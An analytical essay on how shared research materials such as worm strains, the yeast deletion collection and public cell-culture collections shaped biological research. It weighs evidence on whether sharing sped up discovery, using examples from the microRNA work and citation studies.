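François Jacob, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on how bacteria control their genes, tried to introduce the worm at the Pasteur Institute in Paris but gave up and turned to the mouse. In his reports from 1968 to 1970, he blamed technical difficulties with experiments on the worm's physiology and embryos. At that time there was no published set of mutants, no description of the worm's cells and no community to ask for help. Jacob's failure fits the view that newcomers needed those things, but it is only one case, and the worm may have been a poor choice for the experiments he wanted to do.

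### The first mutants and the first map

Brenner soaked worms in a chemical that causes mutations and searched their descendants for animals that moved oddly or had the wrong shape. *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (1974) describes 619 mutants, about 300 of which he had characterised. He placed 96 genes on six linkage groups (sets of genes that tend to be inherited together), which matched the worm's six chromosomes.

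To find out whether two mutants with the same defect have a fault in the same gene, a geneticist crosses them. If the faults are in different genes, each parent supplies a normal copy of the gene that is faulty in the other, and the offspring usually look normal. If the faults are in the same gene, the offspring have no normal copy of it and show the defect. Brenner had 21 mutants that twitched, and these crosses showed that all of them had faults in one gene, *unc-22*.

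A laboratory that finds a twitching worm can test whether the mutation is in *unc-22* with one set of crosses, but only if it can get a living *unc-22* mutant. Without an exchange of strains, different laboratories would have given different names to the same gene and could not easily have found out. At their first meeting, in 1977, worm researchers also agreed on common rules for naming genes.

Brenner's paper contained full instructions, including recipes for the growth medium and for freezing worms. Many attempts at long-term storage had failed before his colleague John Sulston found that worms survive in liquid nitrogen if they are cooled slowly in glycerol. Brenner later recalled that serious genetic research could begin only after that.

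### Describing every cell

Sulston used a microscope to watch cells divide in living worms. By 1983, he and colleagues including Robert Horvitz and Judith Kimble had traced the complete cell lineage, the family tree of every cell from the fertilised egg to the adult. The tree is almost identical in every worm. In a hermaphrodite, development produces 1,090 cells outside the reproductive line, of which 131 die at predictable points and 959 remain.

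Anyone who had the lineage could look up a cell's normal fate, kill that cell with a laser and see what went wrong. The lineage also gave geneticists a standard for judging mutants, since an extra cell in a particular place is informative only if they know it should have died.

John White, Eileen Southgate and Nichol Thomson, working with Brenner, mapped the worm's nervous system. They photographed thin slices of worms under an electron microscope and followed each nerve cell from slice to slice through about 20,000 images. In 1986 they published a 340-page wiring diagram of the 302 nerve cells and their roughly 8,000 connections. De Chadarevian points out that this standard nervous system was pieced together from several animals. That matters less in worms than it would in mice because individual worms are so alike, but the diagram could not show how much the wiring varies between them.

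Brenner had expected these descriptions to reveal a logical genetic programme, rather like a computer program, that controlled development. By 1984 he had given up the idea, because the lineage was regular but followed no discernible logic. Other researchers could still use the lineage without the theory that had motivated it, which may be one reason why so many groups with different interests found the worm useful.

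### The newsletter and the stock centre

In 1975 Bob Edgar, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, started the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, a newsletter in which researchers described their work before publication. Edgar was the phage geneticist who had helped to create and share the collection of T4 mutants, so the custom of sharing came to worm research partly through people who already practised it. Like the fly workers' newsletter, the *Gazette* saved readers months. In October 1993 they learned from it that green fluorescent protein (GFP), a jellyfish protein that glows under blue light, could mark active genes in a living animal, five months before the journal article came out.

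The *Caenorhabditis* Genetics Center opened at the University of Missouri in 1979, with a contract from the US National Institute on Aging, and later moved to Minnesota. *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) reports that it now holds more than 27,000 strains and fills about 30,000 requests a year. It has only four full-time and two part-time staff. If each part-timer counts as half, that is about 5,400 strains per worker, compared with about 1,070 at the Bloomington fly centre. Much of the difference is due to Sulston's method for freezing worms, since Bloomington keeps its flies as living cultures.

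The centre also saves the laboratories that make strains the work of distributing them. Horvitz's group has produced tens of thousands of strains, and the centre accepted 917 that seemed useful to others. It has received over 40,830 requests for those 917, an average of three or four every working day over its 46 years. Among the studies that used the centre's strains, *Proteasome dysfunction triggers activation of SKN-1A/Nrf1 by the aspartic protease DDI-1* (2016) examined how cells react when their protein-disposal machinery fails. It also used strains from a colleague and from an international project that disables worm genes.

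### Clones before publication

In the 1980s a worm geneticist could map a mutation to a short stretch of chromosome and still spend years finding the gene. Sulston and Alan Coulson set out to remove most of that work. They cut the worm's DNA into large pieces, used microbes to copy each piece, and worked out which of the copied pieces, called clones, overlapped. This let them build a physical map, a series of clones in the same order as the DNA on the chromosome.

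A researcher who had cloned a small DNA fragment near a gene could send it to Sulston and Coulson in Cambridge. They found its place on the physical map and sent back the neighbouring clones, which often contained the whole gene. Each fragment with a known genetic position also helped them align the physical map with the genetic map. Corsi and colleagues write that, as a result, researchers did not hoard DNA before publication.

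This is a difficult case for Kohler's view that abundance made fly workers generous, since races to clone genes should have led to secrecy. Worm researchers seem to have avoided much of that secrecy because disclosure brought an immediate reward and because Sulston, who had deliberately given up independent research, did not compete with them. The evidence comes from three writers who are themselves worm researchers, but the incentive they describe is plausible and does not depend on unusual generosity.

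Worm researchers also divided up the research problems among themselves. One of Brenner's doctoral students recalled that when he arrived, others were already working on the gut, head, tail and muscles, so he got the eggs. De Chadarevian thinks this division became a way to avoid competition as the community grew. Morgan's group was also successful and shared its materials freely, but it let nobody reserve a line of research.

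### The genome and the databases

The physical map led to the first complete genome sequence of an animal, about 100 million DNA letters, published in 1998. The sequencing teams had released their results daily, so other laboratories could use much of the sequence before publication. A researcher with a short piece of a gene could now look up the rest on a computer.

WormBase, which opened in 2000, connects each gene to its mutants, strains and publications. Leonelli and Ankeny (2012), in *Re-thinking organisms*, argue that such databases reinforce the community's collaborative habits, because curators decide which terms and kinds of evidence are acceptable and users have to learn those standards.

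WormAtlas, an online guide to the worm's anatomy, dates from 1998. White later sent its staff eleven crates of the Cambridge electron-microscope images and notes, and they digitised the images. Researchers have since reanalysed them and found things about the nervous system that the original team had not reported. Repeating the microscopy would have taken years and required skills that few laboratories had.

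### How two laboratories found microRNA

Two separate groups used some of these resources to discover microRNAs, very short RNA molecules that turn down other genes. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into a messenger RNA and then reads the messenger. A microRNA sticks to the messenger and interferes with the reading.

The work began with mutant worms whose cells repeat divisions from an earlier stage of development. Martin Chalfie, Horvitz and Sulston described these mutants in 1981, including worms with a faulty *lin-4* gene. They needed the cell lineage to recognise that the repeated divisions belonged to an earlier stage. Their study also depended on self-fertilisation, because *lin-4* mutants have no vulva, the opening for mating and laying eggs. The mutants can still reproduce because they fertilise their own eggs, which hatch inside them.

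Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun both studied such mutants as young researchers in Horvitz's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Worms without a working *lin-14* gene skip early stages, while worms that cannot turn *lin-14* off repeat them, as *lin-4* mutants do. This suggested that *lin-4* normally turns *lin-14* off. The argument relied on comparing and combining mutant strains, so the strains were the essential shared items here.

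The two men then set up separate laboratories in the Boston area. Ruvkun worked on *lin-14*, and the physical map helped him find it. He reported the cloning in 1989, with Sulston and Coulson among his co-authors. His group later showed that worms keep making *lin-14* messenger RNA after they have stopped making much of the protein. In mutants that could not turn the gene off, the messenger RNA was missing part of its tail, which does not code for protein.

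Ambros's group, meanwhile, narrowed *lin-4* to a piece of DNA about 700 letters long. They could find no protein-coding gene in it. Its main product was an RNA of only about 22 letters, and they could not tell from its sequence what it did.

In 1992, the laboratories studying *lin-4* and *lin-14* exchanged their unpublished sequences. In RNA, A pairs with U and G pairs with C, and two strands can bind if their letters pair when one strand runs in the opposite direction. The *lin-4* RNA begins UCCCUGAG, which is GAGUCCCU in reverse and pairs with CUCAGGGA, a sequence in the tail of the *lin-14* messenger RNA. The tail contains seven partial matches to *lin-4* in all. A particular sequence of eight letters should occur by chance only about once in 65,000 positions, and the tail has fewer than 2,000, so the matches were unlikely to be a coincidence.

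Neither group could have seen this from its own sequence alone. They published consecutive papers in the journal *Cell* in 1993. For about six years, it was unclear whether the tiny RNA existed only in worms. Then researchers found that a second one, *let-7*, has an identical sequence in a wide range of animals, including humans, and they soon identified hundreds more. By then they could search genome sequences from several species.

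The decisive exchange was a private arrangement between two people who had worked in the same laboratory on related genes, and it did not go through the stock centre or the newsletter. Shared strains, the lineage and the clone map led each group to its half of the answer, but the groups probably combined the halves before publication because these two people trusted each other.

### What the resources did for four Nobel Prizes

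Ambros and colleagues make a much broader claim for the community's resources. They tell the stories of four Nobel Prizes for work with the worm:

| Prize | Discovery | Main experiments published |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Genes that control organ development and programmed cell death | 1970s to 1990s |
| 2006 | RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA silences a matching gene | 1998 |
| 2008 | GFP as a marker in living cells | 1994 |
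| 2024 | MicroRNA | 1993 |

They conclude that all *C. elegans* studies "would not be possible without" the stock centre, WormBase and WormAtlas. The authors include six of the Nobel laureates and the heads of all three resources, and they acknowledge the NIH grants that fund these resources. The University of Minnesota's *An elegans solution* (2025) quotes Ann Rougvie, a co-author who directs the stock centre, as saying that the group wanted to celebrate and to "make the case" for such centres.

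The dates contradict the broad claim, although their interest alone does not make them wrong and few people know the history better. Brenner published his 1974 paper before any of the three resources existed. WormBase opened after the main experiments behind all four prizes, and WormAtlas opened in the same year as the last of them. Ambros and colleagues nevertheless credit both with helping the RNA interference breakthrough and the initial work on microRNA. A narrower version of the claim could be true, because an online map of the genome existed before WormBase and the newer resources certainly helped later research.

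The role of sharing also differs from prize to prize. The work on cell death depended heavily on the lineage, because Horvitz's group needed to know which cells should die before it could find mutants in which those cells survived. But several of the people who traced the lineage also did the genetics, so the early stages show the value of a thorough description more than the value of sharing it with strangers. For RNA interference, Ambros and colleagues list groups in 15 cities whose exchange of strains, genome data and observations led up to the discovery. This fits better with the idea that sharing sped up the field, although they do not say which group contributed what. Chalfie thought of using GFP because the worm is transparent. Sharing mattered most afterwards, when he sent GFP to other researchers before publication and they found that it worked in many species.

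De Chadarevian puts far less weight on prizewinning ideas. In her account, the worm became a useful tool through years of painstaking description by people who had learned the work in the same laboratory. The Medical Research Council made this possible by giving Brenner generous long-term funding on the strength of his earlier successes. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, would not have given him "a penny". De Chadarevian covers the worm's early years and writes little about the databases, but she identifies long-term funding and shared training as causes, which Ambros and colleagues mostly leave out.

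### Did growth come before or after the resources?

The available figures count different things and have long gaps between them. The first laboratory count comes from de Chadarevian, the 2015 figures from Corsi and colleagues, and the stock centre's figures from Ambros and colleagues.

| Year | New shared resource | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Brenner's mutants and genetic map | |
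| 1975 | *Worm Breeder's Gazette* | |
| 1979 | *Caenorhabditis* Genetics Center | 15 strain requests in its first year |
| 1983 | Complete cell lineage; work on the physical map begins about this time | |
| 1986 | Wiring diagram | |
| 1998 | Genome sequence; WormAtlas | more than 100 laboratories |
| 2000 | WormBase | |
| 2015 | | over 1,000 laboratories and 1,200 papers a year |
| 2025 | | about 30,000 strain requests a year |

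The newsletter and the stock centre came after the field had started to grow. Ambros and colleagues describe a "growing field" whose leaders saw by the mid-1970s that they needed a central collection, and researchers had already begun one informally. The 15 requests in the centre's first year are a poor measure of how many strains were being shared, because laboratories could still get them directly from each other. For the same reason, the later rise to 30,000 is partly due to laboratories ordering from the centre instead of from each other.

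The field grew at first mainly through young scientists, many of them American, who came to Cambridge to work on other projects, took up the worm and started their own groups when they went home. De Chadarevian notes that the Americans had better chances than the Europeans of building independent groups. The supply of jobs therefore affected how fast the field could grow, even though everyone had learned the same methods and could get the same strains.

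The effects of the lineage, wiring diagram and physical map are harder to judge, since the series has no figure for the field's size between 1979 and 1998. After 1998 the number of laboratories rose about tenfold in 17 years, or roughly 14% a year, though the two counts may not be comparable. The genome and WormAtlas arrived at the start of that period, but so did RNA interference, which let researchers silence almost any gene whose sequence they knew. The NIH budget also roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, so the effects of these causes can't be separated by timing.

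The evidence is better that the stock centre made it easy to start working with the worm. Over 4,100 laboratories have obtained strains from it in the past ten years, and only about 1,600 of them are registered worm laboratories. Many of the others mainly study different organisms and order a worm to test a gene they are already interested in. Most of these laboratories probably never become worm laboratories, so their orders are evidence that the worm is widely useful, but not that its field is growing.

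The physical map might allow a stronger test of whether access to clones sped up research. Sulston and Coulson filled in the map gradually, so clones became available for some parts of the chromosomes before others. If access helped, papers on genes in the regions covered first should have increased sooner than papers on similar genes elsewhere. The comparison would have to account for researchers sending in fragments from regions they already cared about.

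## Yeast: one reference strain and a mutant for nearly every gene

In the early decades of worm research, scientists could only order mutants in genes that somebody had already studied. Yeast researchers later made a mutant for nearly every gene in budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the single-celled fungus used in bread and beer. These included thousands of genes whose function nobody knew. With this deletion collection, a laboratory can, for example, find out which genes matter for surviving a drug without guessing in advance. The collection depended on things yeast researchers already shared, including a summer course, a reference strain and a genome sequence.

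### A summer course and a strain from a rotting fig

Gerald Fink and Fred Sherman began teaching yeast genetics at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1970. The course had run every summer for 45 years when Rutgers' *Why Scientists Care About Yeast* described it. An account by Robert Wood Johnson Medical School, where one of the instructors works, describes 16 students spending three weeks on experiments that take the staff months to prepare. If the class was always that size, 45 summers would have trained about 720 people. That is a small number for a large field, but each of them could teach a whole laboratory. The course was also much shorter than the years many early worm researchers had spent in Cambridge learning their methods. The course manual reached people who never attended, and *Getting Started With Yeast* recommends it to beginners.

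According to *The Reference Genome Sequence of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, almost 90% of the genes in the reference strain, S288C, come from a yeast that Emil Mrak isolated in 1938 from a rotting fig near Merced, California. Carl Lindegren crossed this yeast with others and shared his strains, and Robert Mortimer bred S288C from their descendants in the 1950s.

S288C is in some ways an odd choice for a standard. It forms few spores, which geneticists need for their crosses. It also can't grow on the sugar maltose and, unlike some other yeasts, doesn't form filaments when short of nitrogen. *Genome-Wide Analysis of Nucleotide-Level Variation in Commonly Used Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains* lists these drawbacks as reasons many laboratories use other strains. S288C owes much of its position to the genome project, which sequenced it. Later projects that relied on the sequence had a good reason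 to use the same strain.

### Transformation and the genome

In 1978 Albert Hinnen, James Hicks and Fink showed that yeast cells can take up outside DNA and add it to their chromosomes, a process called transformation. They gave a working gene to a mutant that could not make the nutrient leucine, and some of the cells began to grow without added leucine.

Geneticists could now identify the mutated gene in a yeast strain by introducing many different DNA fragments and seeing which one corrected the defect. They could also replace a chosen gene, because yeast tends to insert new DNA where the DNA's ends match the chromosome. By 1993, the matching ends could be short enough for a machine to make to order. Geneticists who knew a gene's sequence could then delete the gene without knowing what it did.

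The sequence came from a project that André Goffeau and Steve Oliver began to organise in 1986. It was about 60 times larger than any earlier sequencing effort, so they divided it among separate teams, which took whole chromosomes. In the European network, a coordinator for each chromosome cut it into overlapping pieces and sent these to different laboratories, which returned the sequences for assembly. Giaever and Nislow (2014), in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*, give the size of the network as 35 laboratories. That many had sequenced the first chromosome by 1992, so the total for the whole genome was probably higher.

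The yeast genome sequence, finished in 1996, was the first complete one for any organism whose cells have a nucleus. It contained about 6,200 likely genes, whereas geneticists had mapped only 769 when the project started, according to *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology*. Biologists could suggest a function for only about 40% of the likely genes. Geneticists usually started with a strange-looking mutant and then looked for the gene responsible, but they couldn't study a gene this way if they had no mutant for it.

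### How the collection was built

Some laboratories had already tried making mutants at random. One project produced over 11,000, but they affected only about 2,000 genes because random changes hit some genes repeatedly and miss others. In 1998 a consortium of 16 laboratories set out to delete the genes one by one.

The NIH would not give a single project more than $500,000 a year, so Mark Johnston at Washington University in St. Louis and Ronald Davis at Stanford applied separately. Johnston received $1.26 million to make the strains, and Davis received $1.05 million for the synthetic DNA. The two grants come to about $390 per gene, but the full cost was higher because the European Union also supported some of the work.

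For most genes, the laboratories worked as follows:

1. Stanford made a piece of DNA called a cassette. In the middle was a marker, a gene that protects yeast from the drug geneticin. Next to the marker were two barcodes, sequences of 20 DNA letters unique to that strain. The outer ends, 45 letters each, matched the DNA on either side of the target gene.
2. A partner laboratory put the cassette into yeast cells that had two copies of every gene. In some cells, the cassette took the place of one copy of the target.
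3. The laboratory added geneticin, which killed the cells without the marker. It then tested whether the survivors had the cassette in the right place.
4. Finally, it made the cells form spores, which have only one copy of each gene. Each cell gives four spores, and two of them lack the target gene. If those two never grow, the gene is essential.

There are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 letters, so it was easy to find several thousand that are hard to confuse. The first round succeeded for 92% of the genes attempted. Stanford redesigned the cassettes that had failed, and by 2002 the consortium had deleted 96.5% of the genes it could design cassettes for. The full collection has more than 21,000 strains because most genes have four deletion strains. One is missing one of the gene's two copies, and another is missing both. The other two are of types that normally carry only one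 copy of each gene and can mate with each other.

### Growing thousands of strains in one flask

The barcodes let researchers test all the strains together. They mix the strains in roughly equal numbers, let them grow, and then extract the DNA. Every barcode sits between the same two short sequences, so one chemical reaction can copy them all. Early studies measured the barcodes with DNA chips, and later ones counted them by sequencing.

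Here is an example with invented counts. A researcher splits a mixed pool between two flasks, adds a drug to one, and lets both cultures double ten times. She then counts the same total number of barcodes from each flask. Most strains behave like strain A.

| Strain lacking gene | Count without drug | Count with drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 250 |
| C | 400 | 400 |
| D | 1,000 | 2,000 |

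With the drug, strain B ends at a quarter of its normal count, so it doubled about eight times, two fewer than strain A. Gene B therefore helps yeast survive the drug. Strain D did better than the rest, so gene D may make the drug more harmful. Strain C is scarce in both flasks because it always grows slowly. Without the first flask, the researcher might have blamed the drug.

Longer experiments reveal smaller defects. A strain that doubles 5% less often than the others falls three doublings behind over 60 generations, leaving it at an eighth of its expected share. *Functional Characterization of the S. cerevisiae Genome by Gene Deletion* (Winzeler, Shoemaker and colleagues, 1999) reported a competition of about this length among 558 strains. In that competition, 40% of the strains had a growth defect in at least one of two media, according to *From beer to breadboards* (Gaikani, Stolar and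 colleagues, 2024). The collection was about a third complete at the time, and 17% of the 2,026 genes deleted so far were essential.

### What testing every gene revealed

Guri Giaever and colleagues announced the complete collection in 2002. They had deleted 5,916 genes, of which about 1,100 (18.7%) were essential. They also grew the strains lacking both copies of a gene under five kinds of stress, such as high salt, and with the antifungal drug nystatin.

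They found little overlap between the genes a cell needs under stress and the genes it makes more active under the same stress. At the time, many biologists took a rise in a gene's activity as a sign that the cell needed the gene. Other groups soon got the same result with chemicals that damage DNA. Researchers who deleted only the genes they already suspected could easily have missed how little the two groups of genes overlap, especially if they had chosen which genes to delete by their activity.

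Even familiar genes turned out to have unknown roles. One early screen found 268 genes that affect a yeast's response to a toxin that some yeasts release to kill others. Earlier research had connected only 15 of these genes with sensitivity to the toxin.

Drug companies have used the strains that are missing one of their two copies of a gene to look for drug targets. A drug often works by blocking one protein. A cell with only one copy of the gene for that protein tends to make less of it, so a smaller dose is enough to harm the cell. The most sensitive strain therefore often points to the drug's target. Researchers used this method to identify the target of cladosporin, a compound that might lead to a malaria drug.

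### Maps of gene pairs

Deleting one gene often has little effect because another gene can perform the same function. To find such pairs, researchers cross two mutants and measure how well the offspring that lack both genes grow. Suppose one deletion reduces a colony to 80% of normal size and another reduces it to 50%. If the two genes work independently, the double mutant should reach 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A smaller colony, say 10%, indicates a negative interaction, a sign that each gene partly makes up for the loss of the other. A larger colony, say 60%, indicates a positive interaction, which can arise when both genes belong to the same pathway and the first deletion has already disrupted it.

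The collection made it possible to do this with robots. A laboratory makes a mutant with a second drug-resistance marker, crosses it with thousands of strains from the collection, and uses both drugs to kill everything except the double mutants. Costanzo, Wallace and colleagues (2010) examined 5.4 million gene pairs and obtained interaction profiles for about 75% of yeast genes. A profile is the list of a gene's interactions with all the others, and genes with similar profiles tend to work together. Researchers can therefore provisionally infer what an unknown gene does from genes with similar profiles.

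Essential genes were harder to include because a strain missing one dies. Researchers instead used altered versions of these genes that work at lower temperatures and fail at higher ones. With these, *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016) extended the map to more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Essential genes had especially many interactions. Without a shared collection, the researchers would have had to make thousands of strains before starting the first cross.

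### Whether the collection made the field grow

Yeast research was already large and well organised by 2002, so the collection can't have started the field's growth. It could have started a new kind of research within the field or brought in outsiders. *Genome-Wide Generation of Yeast Gene Deletion Strains* (2001) predicted that laboratories without special knowledge of yeast would find it easier to use, but there seems to be no count of how many did.

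The available figures measure how much the collection has been used. Giaever and Nislow, who both worked on it, found 2,231 publications that cited the 1999 or 2002 paper. They also went through the articles that the main yeast database listed as large-scale screens, of which there were only 205. Many of the other papers probably cited the project as a milestone, borrowed its methods or used a single strain. Giaever and Nislow put the number of screens at over 1,000, while Gaikani and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis of about 14,500 screens. One article can report hundreds of screens, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of a screen, so the difference doesn't mean that screening grew fourteenfold.

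The method spread, and researchers working on *E. coli* and *Arabidopsis* built their own mutant collections. Giaever and Nislow also asked the leaders of the 16 original laboratories about the project's effects. Several thought that easy access had been critical to its impact, and many said the project had strengthened collaboration among yeast researchers, though they were all judging their own work.

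### Errors that travel with the strains

Each strain in the collection should differ from normal yeast by one gene, but many have other mutations too. In one case, 96 strains from a single plate all had an extra mutation in *MSH3*, a DNA repair gene. The plate held deletions of neighbouring genes, so a screen for DNA repair genes could have made a whole stretch of chromosome look important for repair.

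Some extra mutations arise because of the deletion itself. If losing a gene slows a cell's growth, a descendant with a second mutation that restores it will gradually take over the culture. Copying the collection requires regrowing it, which gives such descendants another chance to take over. *Genome evolution in yeast reveals connections between rare mutations in human cancers* estimates that, for about 75% of the non-essential genes, deleting the gene has led to a second mutation with a noticeable effect in a sizeable part of the culture. The exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from two kinds of test.

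For *Genome architecture and stability in the S. cerevisiae knockout collection* (2019), Puddu, Herzog and colleagues sequenced nearly all of the 4,732 strains that lack both copies of a gene. About 52% of the colonies had an abnormal number of chromosomes, though usually only some of the cells seemed to be affected. An earlier study had found abnormal numbers in 8% of strains, but it used a less direct method and a different version of the collection. Some of the changes seemed to compensate for the missing gene. Many genes for the cell's protein-making machinery have a near-identical twin elsewhere in the genome, and in 28 of 97 such cases the strain had gained an extra copy of the chromosome with the twin. Other mutations occurred mainly in strains from one consortium laboratory, which suggests that the laboratory's starting cells already had them.

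These faults weaken one of the main benefits of sharing. If ten laboratories test the same faulty strain, they may all get the same wrong result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Laboratories can also get different results from shared strains. Three screens for genes that yeast needs for respiration had only 176 genes in common, about half of the genes on each list.

Deleting one gene can also damage its neighbour, because yeast genes lie close together. Such damage accidentally helped researchers who were looking for the target of tenovin, a compound that activates a protein involved in preventing cancer. The collection had no strain for the true target, *SIR2*, but the deletion of a doubtful gene next to it had removed the first 300 letters of *SIR2*, and that strain was unusually sensitive to the compound.

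The peculiarities of S288C affect the whole collection. Other researchers deleted genes in a strain called Sigma 1278b and found some that were essential there but not in S288C. The consortium's strains also lack several genes for making nutrients, which is convenient in the laboratory but can change how the strains grow. In *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections*, Acton, Lee and colleagues (2017) found that differences in genetic background between three versions of the collection had unexpected effects on how strains respond to stress.

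On the other hand, results from a mixture of backgrounds would have been harder to interpret, because deleting the same gene can affect each background differently. By August 2000, the European stock centre EUROSCARF held 22,472 deletion strains in four backgrounds, according to *Comparison of the Proteomes of Three Yeast Wild Type Strains* (2001). Yeast without the gene *SSH1* grows slowly in two of these backgrounds and normally in a third.

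### Finding and correcting the errors

Users found many of the faults and reported them on the project's website. Angela Chu, who looked after the collection at Stanford, used these reports to prepare version 2.0 with Giaever and Michael Snyder. It added about 300 strains, including replacements for faulty ones, but it did not correct the copies that other labs already had. Puddu and colleagues worked from a copy bought in 2001, so some of the faults they found may be specific to that copy.

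When a strain lacked the expected deletion, Puddu and colleagues could often use its barcode to work out which strain it really was. They published their results gene by gene, so other researchers can look up a strain before using it. Software such as *GenoPipe* can now check a strain's identity from ordinary sequencing data.

Groups that make large maps also filter the strains. Boone Lab's *The Genetic Landscape of the Cell*, the data page for the 2010 interaction map, records that the team removed 408 of its 4,293 deletion mutants because they were of poor quality or did not work with the method. The team also corrected inconsistent growth figures for 96 strains.

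The usual test for a single strain is to put the missing gene back. If the defect remains, it has another cause. *Recurrent background mutations in WHI2 impair proteostasis* traced a fault in the disposal of damaged proteins to an unplanned mutation in the gene *WHI2*. Adding a normal copy of *WHI2* corrected it. Giaever and Nislow also recommend strains with both copies of the target gene deleted, since a harmful second mutation in one copy of a different gene usually has no effect if the other copy is normal. But fewer than 5% of screens have used them, partly out of habit and partly because strains with a single copy of each gene are easier to cross.

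The collection is still in use. Barazandeh, Gaikani and colleagues (2025), in *Barcode sequencing*, present barcode counting as a method that works on different makes of sequencing machine. A 2026 study of fermentation, *Transcriptomic shift in ethanol and amino acid metabolic genes regulated by Med15*, needed only one strain, which lacks the gene *MED15*. The researchers put back either the laboratory version of the gene or a version from one of three wine yeasts. All four resulting strains come from the same deletion strain, so they should share any second mutation it already had, and such a mutation could not easily explain a difference between them.

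## Cell cultures and engineered mice: what happened when access became easier

The histories of the fly, the worm and yeast cannot separate the effect of sharing from the organisms' other advantages. Economists have found two cases in which access to research materials changed suddenly while the materials stayed the same. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied cell cultures and other biological materials that moved into a large public collection. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied mice that were hard to use legally until the NIH negotiated easier terms with the company that controlled the patents. Scott Stern co-wrote both studies, and they use the same method, so they are not fully independent.

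Both studies measure use by counting citations. A laboratory that creates a cell line or a mouse usually publishes an article describing it, and later users normally cite that article. Yearly citation counts therefore show roughly how much research uses each material.

### Comparing the changes in two groups

The obvious approach is to count citations before and after access improved. But citations to an article usually rise for a few years and then fall as it ages, whatever happens to the material. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in one group with the change in another group over the same period. Here is an example with invented figures for citations per article per year:

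| | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials that became easier to get | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Materials whose access did not change | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Easier access increased citations by an estimated 50%. Citations to the materials that became easier to get fell from 10 to 9, while articles in the other group lost 40% of their citations over the same years. If the first group had aged in the same way, it would have dropped to 6, so it had 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 times the expected citations. Proportions work better than subtraction here because the second group lost 8 citations a year, and taking 8 from the first group would leave it with an implausible 2.

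The studies apply this reasoning to many articles and years at once. They treat the expected number of citations to an article in a given year as

usual level of the article × effect of its age × effect of the calendar year × R

where R is 1 until access improves and afterwards takes whatever value fits the data best. In the example, R is 1.5.

The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path if access had not changed. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed the same path before the change, and whether access improved because somebody already expected the material to become popular.

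### Moving materials into a public collection

The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Manassas, Virginia, is the world's largest biological resource centre, a stock centre for cell lines, microorganisms and DNA. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, Furman and Stern identified 108 articles whose materials had suddenly moved there from less accessible collections. They compared these with 108 similar articles whose materials were as accessible as before. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135%, depending on the estimate.

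Furman and Stern (2006) write in an earlier version of the paper that deposits in the ATCC often result from shocks unrelated to the materials. For example, scientists often abandon even well-maintained collections, and the next owner may then take popular and obscure materials together. This makes it less likely that the rise in citations only reflects scientists' skill at picking materials to deposit. Bloomington took in many fly stocks for a similar reason when the centre in Ohio closed. In a 2007 presentation, *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern also reported that the extra citations appeared only after a deposit and grew with time, as one would expect if the deposit caused them.

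In the same presentation, articles linked to the collection had 108% more citations than the controls for reasons other than the deposit, and gained another 91% after it. The deposit accounts for slightly less than a doubling, but someone who just compared deposited materials with others would have found a ratio of about four to one (2.08 × 1.91) and might have credited all of it to sharing.

### What certification adds to access

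A resource centre also checks that materials are correctly labelled. From the 1960s to the 1990s, dozens of supposedly different human cell lines were really HeLa cells, which had contaminated the cultures. HeLa cells descend from those of one person, Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951. Researchers who believed they were comparing two kinds of cancer could have been comparing two samples of HeLa cells. Furman and Stern note that contamination was common in elite laboratories too, so a laboratory's good reputation was little assurance that its cells were correctly identified.

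Without checks, free exchange can spread mislabelled cultures to more laboratories. The laboratory that made a culture may also have reasons not to help others test it. Other scientists might find a mistake, and the laboratory can sometimes demand co-authorship in return for a sample. When a centre sends materials to any qualified scientist, the original laboratory no longer decides who receives them.

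Centres also keep materials that nobody has a use for yet. Thomas Brock discovered the heat-loving bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in Yellowstone National Park in 1967. In 1983 Kary Mullis conceived the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA that needed a heat-resistant enzyme like the one this bacterium makes. A laboratory that discarded every culture after a few years without requests might have thrown this one away.

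*The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes a more ordinary benefit. A laboratory that obtains the identical strain can repeat a published experiment directly, without working out again which conditions suit the strain.

The ATCC study can't separate the effect of certification from that of access because the move changed both. The best clue is that citations rose by 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and by 70% for articles in leading ones. Perhaps readers were less sure of work from lesser-known journals, and certification reassured them. But they may also have had less chance of getting the material from someone they knew, in which case access would explain the difference. The larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in citations, either. An article with 5 citations a year would gain about 6 from a 116% rise, while one with 20 would gain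 14 from a 70% rise.

### The cost of an extra citation

Furman and Stern also asked whether funders would get more from another experiment or from preserving the materials of experiments they had already paid for. An earlier study of US university biology in the 1980s had estimated that ordinary research cost $2,400 to $4,200 per citation received within five years. For comparison, Furman and Stern assumed that each deposit cost $10,000, a fairly high estimate. They used several figures for the citations a deposit would add in five years, depending on how heavily that kind of article is usually cited.

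| Type of article | Extra citations per deposit | Cost per extra citation | Times cheaper than research at $2,400 per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a resource centre | 36.8 | $272 | 8.8 |
| From a top-ten university | 13.9 | $719 | 3.3 |
| From a random university | 8.1 | $1,235 | 1.9 |

The last column is recalculated from the other figures. The slides instead give 10.6, 4.0 and 2.8, which would require ordinary research to cost about $2,900 to $3,500 per citation. That is within the published range but higher than the $2,400 printed beside the results. MIT News mentions only the factor of ten and adds that the economists acknowledge the calculation is rough.

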